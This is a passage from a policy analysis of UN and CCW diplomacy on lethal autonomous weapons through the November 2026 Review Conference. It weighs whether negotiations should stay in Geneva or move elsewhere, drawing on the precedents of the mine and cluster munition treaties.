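Brazil's statement came two months before the First Committee adopted resolution 80/57, which refers to future negotiations, so the demand had already been made in Geneva when the Assembly took it up. The largest increase followed the resolution, but the African parties had their own reasons to want a binding instrument, and there is no clear evidence that the Assembly's vote influenced them.

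The count is also limited because states were supporting versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the changes of the final week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Austria took the same view.

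The states that spoke most in the drafting were less supportive of a treaty than the membership as a whole. Of the 26 countries most active in the formal discussions of March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often. By the last morning of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had made ten or more interventions.

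### The Assembly's fourth vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, the First Committee adopted its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That was seven more votes than in 2025 and one fewer than in 2023, so support had recovered after the American change of policy. But by early September, Automated Decision Research had counted 130 states that had ever expressed general support for a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the states that voted for the resolution had not done so by then.

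The expert group had left the main decision to the Review Conference. Its report recommended that the conference endorse the elements and "decide by consensus" how the group should continue. At the preparatory meeting, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United Kingdom and China each supported a new mandate without saying it should be to negotiate a treaty.

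Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference launch negotiations (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Guterres supported their aim in a video message, asking for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Russia and Israel joined the United States in opposing binding measures.

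The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Such disputes had already disrupted the CCW. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the parties' 2025 annual meeting had a shortened format, with no general debate, and lasted 31 minutes. The lost time at the Review Conference left less of the week for the mandate, and negotiators spent the last night on a few words.

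The talks were due to finish on Friday 20 November but ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, which probably explains why press accounts of the outcome differ. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported a final declaration, approval of estimated costs for 2027 and an unresolved mandate, but it appeared on Friday afternoon, about 12 hours before the talks ended. Reuters and the Associated Press reported on Saturday that the parties had agreed to continue for two years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

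Negotiating an instrument means bargaining over a text that governments intend to adopt. Elaborating one means working out its content, which can include the same drafting but carries a weaker commitment to finish. Elaboration can still lead to a treaty. In 2019, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. That committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, however, while the CCW's parties left the legal form open.

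The expert group's mandate of December 2021, which United Nations (2022) reproduces, also contained the word. The group's task has advanced from elaborating measures in 2021 to elaborating elements of an instrument in 2023 and now an instrument itself. Russia can still treat the group as a forum for discussion, and Austria can use the same meetings to draft a protocol, but neither can adopt anything without the other.

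Resolution 80/57 had asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements, with a view to negotiations. The parties completed the elements, as their 2023 mandate already required, but did not agree to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing "but could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

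## Whether the two forums complement each other or compete

Almost every government that speaks on autonomous weapons wants the CCW to deal with them. Governments disagree about whether other forums should also take up the subject, and about what to do if the expert group never produces a treaty. Russia wants to keep the subject entirely within the CCW. Austria and its co-sponsors use the Assembly to support the CCW talks and push them forward. Campaigners would negotiate elsewhere if the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty, but hardly any government has publicly said it would do the same.

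### Keeping the subject in the CCW

On 4 November 2025, the Russian delegation told the First Committee that the CCW was "the sole optimal setting" for the issue (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegation saw no added value in the New York consultations and did not want the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. It also thought that letting campaigners, academics and companies take part on an equal footing with states was counterproductive. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that discussion in any other forum would be "counterproductive".

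The United States, Israel and India also prefer the CCW, but they don't share all of Russia's objections. The American explanation of vote confirms that a main reason for voting no was resolution 80/57's reference to future negotiations, which the delegation said "does not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW". It added that the New York consultations "were not helpful" and that the Assembly should not return to the subject while the Geneva process was still under way. On the opening day of the September 2026 meeting, the delegation called the CCW "the best and most credible forum", according to the United Nations transcript. Later in the meeting, it asked for more sessions a year and specialist subgroups.

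However, the United States does not object to every discussion outside Geneva. When it rejected the Assembly's resolution on military AI in general, it said it welcomed engagement with other countries outside the UN (United Nations, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). Its complaint seems to be mainly about the Assembly.

Israel's objection was narrower. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), Israel voted no because the text implied that the expert group's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework, which was outside the group's mandate.

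India voted for the Assembly resolution. In its written explanation, India (2025) called the CCW the appropriate forum and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns. It abstained only on the paragraph about human rights law, which it considers outside the First Committee's remit. In September 2026 it warned against "parallel mandates" and parallel sets of rules. India evidently accepts an Assembly resolution that leaves the work in Geneva, but would probably oppose one that started a second negotiation.

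China abstained and asked states not to disrupt the expert group, but it wants a legally binding instrument once states have agreed on the defining characteristics of the weapons. Iran also abstained and, although it is not a party to the CCW, called the expert group the most appropriate forum.

### Using the Assembly to support Geneva

The sponsors of the Assembly resolutions present them as a complement to the CCW. Even Stop Killer Robots, which wanted more, accepted that the sponsors had taken care to draft the 2024 text that way. The sponsors' case is partly about who participates. The Philippines, a co-sponsor in 2025, told the CCW's preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons should not be "a matter to be discussed mainly by the great military powers". The sponsors also cite the Assembly's wider subject matter.

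Sponsors talk less openly about political pressure, but some have shown impatience with consensus. Sri Lanka, another co-sponsor, told the preparatory meeting that consensus "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress". Austria has been blunter about the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that also decides by consensus and has negotiated nothing for almost 30 years. Austria said in November 2025 that the body "cannot be held hostage by consensus, interpreted as a veto".

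None of this means the sponsors want to leave the CCW. In September 2026, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand all asked for negotiations there. Brazil said that the Convention offered the best path to meaningful rules, but that states could not postpone them indefinitely.

The United Kingdom's position shows how far the camps overlap. It has backed the Assembly resolutions, and in November 2025 it delivered a statement on behalf of 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. They thanked Austria and supported the call for the expert group to complete its work, but insisted that "any future negotiations must take place within the framework of the CCW". Türkiye joined this statement and then abstained in the plenary vote.

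South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, as Austria does, but it cautioned against moving the talks outside the CCW. A state's vote for an Assembly resolution is therefore weak evidence that it wants a second forum, and a state that prefers the CCW may still want a treaty.

### Negotiating elsewhere if necessary

Stop Killer Robots wants a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". At the New York consultations, Stop Killer Robots (2025) argued that "every voice must be at the table" if a treaty was to deal with the full effects of these weapons. But the campaign does not think every state has to agree. Its briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), asked them to seek a CCW protocol first, although it called the choice of forum "less important than starting the process itself". It also said that if some states refused to join, the others should go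 ahead without them.

No government went that far in the September 2026 debate on the expert group's future. Panama came closest, doubting the value of keeping a group that would repeat the discussions of the past ten years. It proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days at most if the mandate stayed much the same. It also suggested looking at Article 8 of the Convention, under which a majority of parties can call a treaty conference.

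After the Review Conference, Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave Deen his personal view that the states most committed to binding rules were "increasingly prepared" to pursue them outside a blocked CCW. He thought the decision to do so would depend on what the group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether supporters of a treaty have the political will to act.

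### Whether talks elsewhere weaken the Geneva work

Russia has argued since the first resolution that the Assembly's involvement undermines the expert group. According to the United Nations record of 2023, its delegation described this as the aim of the text, and the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated the charge in 2024. South Korea and South Africa argue more mildly that spreading the subject over several forums could deepen divisions and make the results less coherent. A practical concern is that small delegations have few experts to send. In addition to the talks on autonomous weapons, the First Committee approved three days of exchanges on military AI in Geneva for 2026.

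The evidence so far does not support the fear that the Assembly's work would seriously harm the expert group. The Assembly's consultations took two days, compared with 30 days of formal expert group meetings over three years. Russia itself complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions in New York, so the meeting probably didn't disrupt much. After three Assembly resolutions, the expert group still agreed on its most detailed text to date.

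It is harder to show that the resolutions helped. Russia and the resolutions' sponsors both seem to think that Assembly debates put pressure on the CCW, though they disagree about whether that is good. But the pressure had clear limits, since Russia and the United States did not give way on the main question of a negotiating mandate.

The history of cluster munitions suggests that a rival negotiation would affect the CCW differently from a rival discussion. These weapons scatter bomblets over a wide area, and many fail to explode until a civilian disturbs them. At the CCW's Review Conference in 2006, the parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway began its own treaty process in February 2007. That November, the CCW's parties, including the United States, told their experts to "negotiate a proposal". The timing suggests that Norway's process helped bring about this decision,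 but does not prove it.

But the rival treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, also made a CCW agreement harder. Many of the states that had accepted a ban would not endorse a weaker protocol permitting some of the weapons they had given up, and the CCW negotiations in Geneva collapsed in 2011. Supporters of the CCW therefore have reason to worry that parallel rules would make agreement there harder. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have not created such rules, nor have they raised the prospect of a treaty written without the military powers.

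### Wide membership and the military powers

Both forums include the countries that have the weapons. Japan stressed that the CCW's 128 parties include the major players, and the United States said the CCW had "all of the key countries". China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are also members of the UN, so moving talks to the Assembly would not exclude them, but it would take away their ability to block a decision.

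States outside the CCW have a legitimate grievance, since a weapon can harm their people whether or not they have joined. The usual reply is that they can attend as observers. At the New York consultations, in den Bosch invited them to do so or, preferably, to join the Convention, and the British group repeated the invitation. Any state that accepts at least two of the protocols can join. A new party can block decisions just as the United States can, but this does little to help a state that wants a treaty, because it still cannot outvote other parties.

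The military powers' presence is valuable only if it leads to rules that they accept. The September 2026 text is some evidence that it can, although Russia and the United States gave up little by accepting non-binding elements. A country without autonomous weapons may have to choose between weak rules that include the main users and stronger rules that don't.

### What treaties without the military powers have achieved

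Singapore put the case for waiting most clearly in September 2026. It said many consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that one without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Three earlier treaties offer some evidence on whether Singapore is right. Their supporters concluded each one after a consensus-based process had failed to give them what they wanted.

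| Treaty | How states concluded it | Who is in | Who is out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban after the CCW had only tightened its rules on mines | About 160 states, including most of Europe | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway led willing states after the CCW did not agree to negotiate a treaty | About 110 states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom | China, India, Israel, Russia, United States |
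| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | The Assembly adopted it by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a UN conference | 117 states by November 2025, including China | India and Russia; Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify |

The treaties have changed what their members do. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. There is also evidence that the treaties have influenced states outside them. Singapore belongs to neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty, and told the First Committee that blanket bans may be counterproductive. Yet in 1998, the year after states concluded the mine treaty, it indefinitely stopped exporting anti-personnel mines. It did the same for cluster munitions in November 2008, a month before that treaty opened for signature. India also has a moratorium on transferring mines.

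The influence has been weakest on large armies at war, where it matters most. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, as Lithuania told the First Committee, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023.

Some members have also left these treaties. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw from the mine treaty in 2025, all citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania, which had already left the cluster munition treaty that March, said it could not accept "unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense". Russia presented the withdrawals as proof that the mine treaty was weak and unreliable. After years of abstaining, the United States voted against the Assembly's annual resolution on the cluster munition treaty. It said that leaving such treaties to strengthen national defence was "not regrettable" but "commendable".

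All five of these countries joined the British statement that negotiations on autonomous weapons must stay in the CCW. Governments that have just given up a ban because Russia was not bound by it are unlikely to accept another that does not bind Russia. This is perhaps the best evidence for Singapore's argument, and it comes from Europe, where the two earlier bans had much of their support.

The comparison with landmines is weak in other ways, not all of which support the sceptics' case. By the 1990s, mines had been killing and injuring civilians for decades, so campaigners could point to the victims and to a specific object that had harmed them. Autonomy is a capability, often in software, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. That would make it harder for outsiders to spot a violation and shame the state responsible. On the other hand,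 the two-tier approach would leave many autonomous weapons lawful, so an army would lose less if its state joined than it did by giving up all its mines.

The Arms Trade Treaty is a poor match for a different reason. It regulates transfers of weapons rather than banning a type of weapon, and when the Assembly voted on it in April 2013, only three states voted against it and the United States voted in favour. The states resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons include the United States, Russia and Israel. The case shows that a vote can get a text adopted despite a few isolated objectors, but it is little guide to what happens when the main military powers object.

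### Routes to a treaty

The Assembly could open negotiations itself. It voted to do so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions. The following July, 122 states adopted a treaty banning them. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty.

Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly would at least avoid one complaint. Egypt, Iran and Pakistan all criticise the cluster munition treaty because states negotiated it outside the UN. How states adopt the treaty would still matter to some of them, though. Iran also rejects calls to join the Arms Trade Treaty, partly because states did not adopt it by consensus.

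A majority of the Assembly would plausibly support negotiations, but it may be smaller than the votes so far suggest. The paragraph of resolution 80/57 that mentions future negotiations passed in the plenary by 138 votes to 5. Even if all 15 states in the British group voted for that paragraph and would oppose talks in New York, the result would be 123 to 20, still well above two-thirds. But India and South Africa also oppose parallel processes, and other states may have voted for the paragraph because it did not specify a forum.

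Alternatively, willing states could hold a separate treaty conference, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. They would need a government to host and lead it, as Canada and Norway did. Participants could set their own rules, and the rules at both earlier conferences allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Under such a rule, no single state could block the treaty, but opponents would have little reason to attend.

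The remaining option is to use the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol on a type of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks all parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority agree, which now means 65 of the 128, he must convene one and invite all states, including those outside the Convention. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, one more than necessary. Automated Decision Research put the number at 70 by 4 September. Being ready to negotiate does not commit a state to this procedure, but according to Panama, a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore listed it among the options.

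The campaign's briefing explains how a majority can convene the conference, but not how the conference would adopt a protocol. Under Article 8, the states at the conference may agree on protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The article does not mention consensus, but states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, so the natural reading is that a new protocol would need consensus too.

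Supporters of a vote could answer that the phrase refers only to adoption at an international conference. Under the general law of treaties, such a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose a different rule by the same majority. Russia or the United States would almost certainly dispute that reading. A majority of CCW parties can therefore start treaty negotiations without the consent of these two states, but may need it to finish them inside the Convention.
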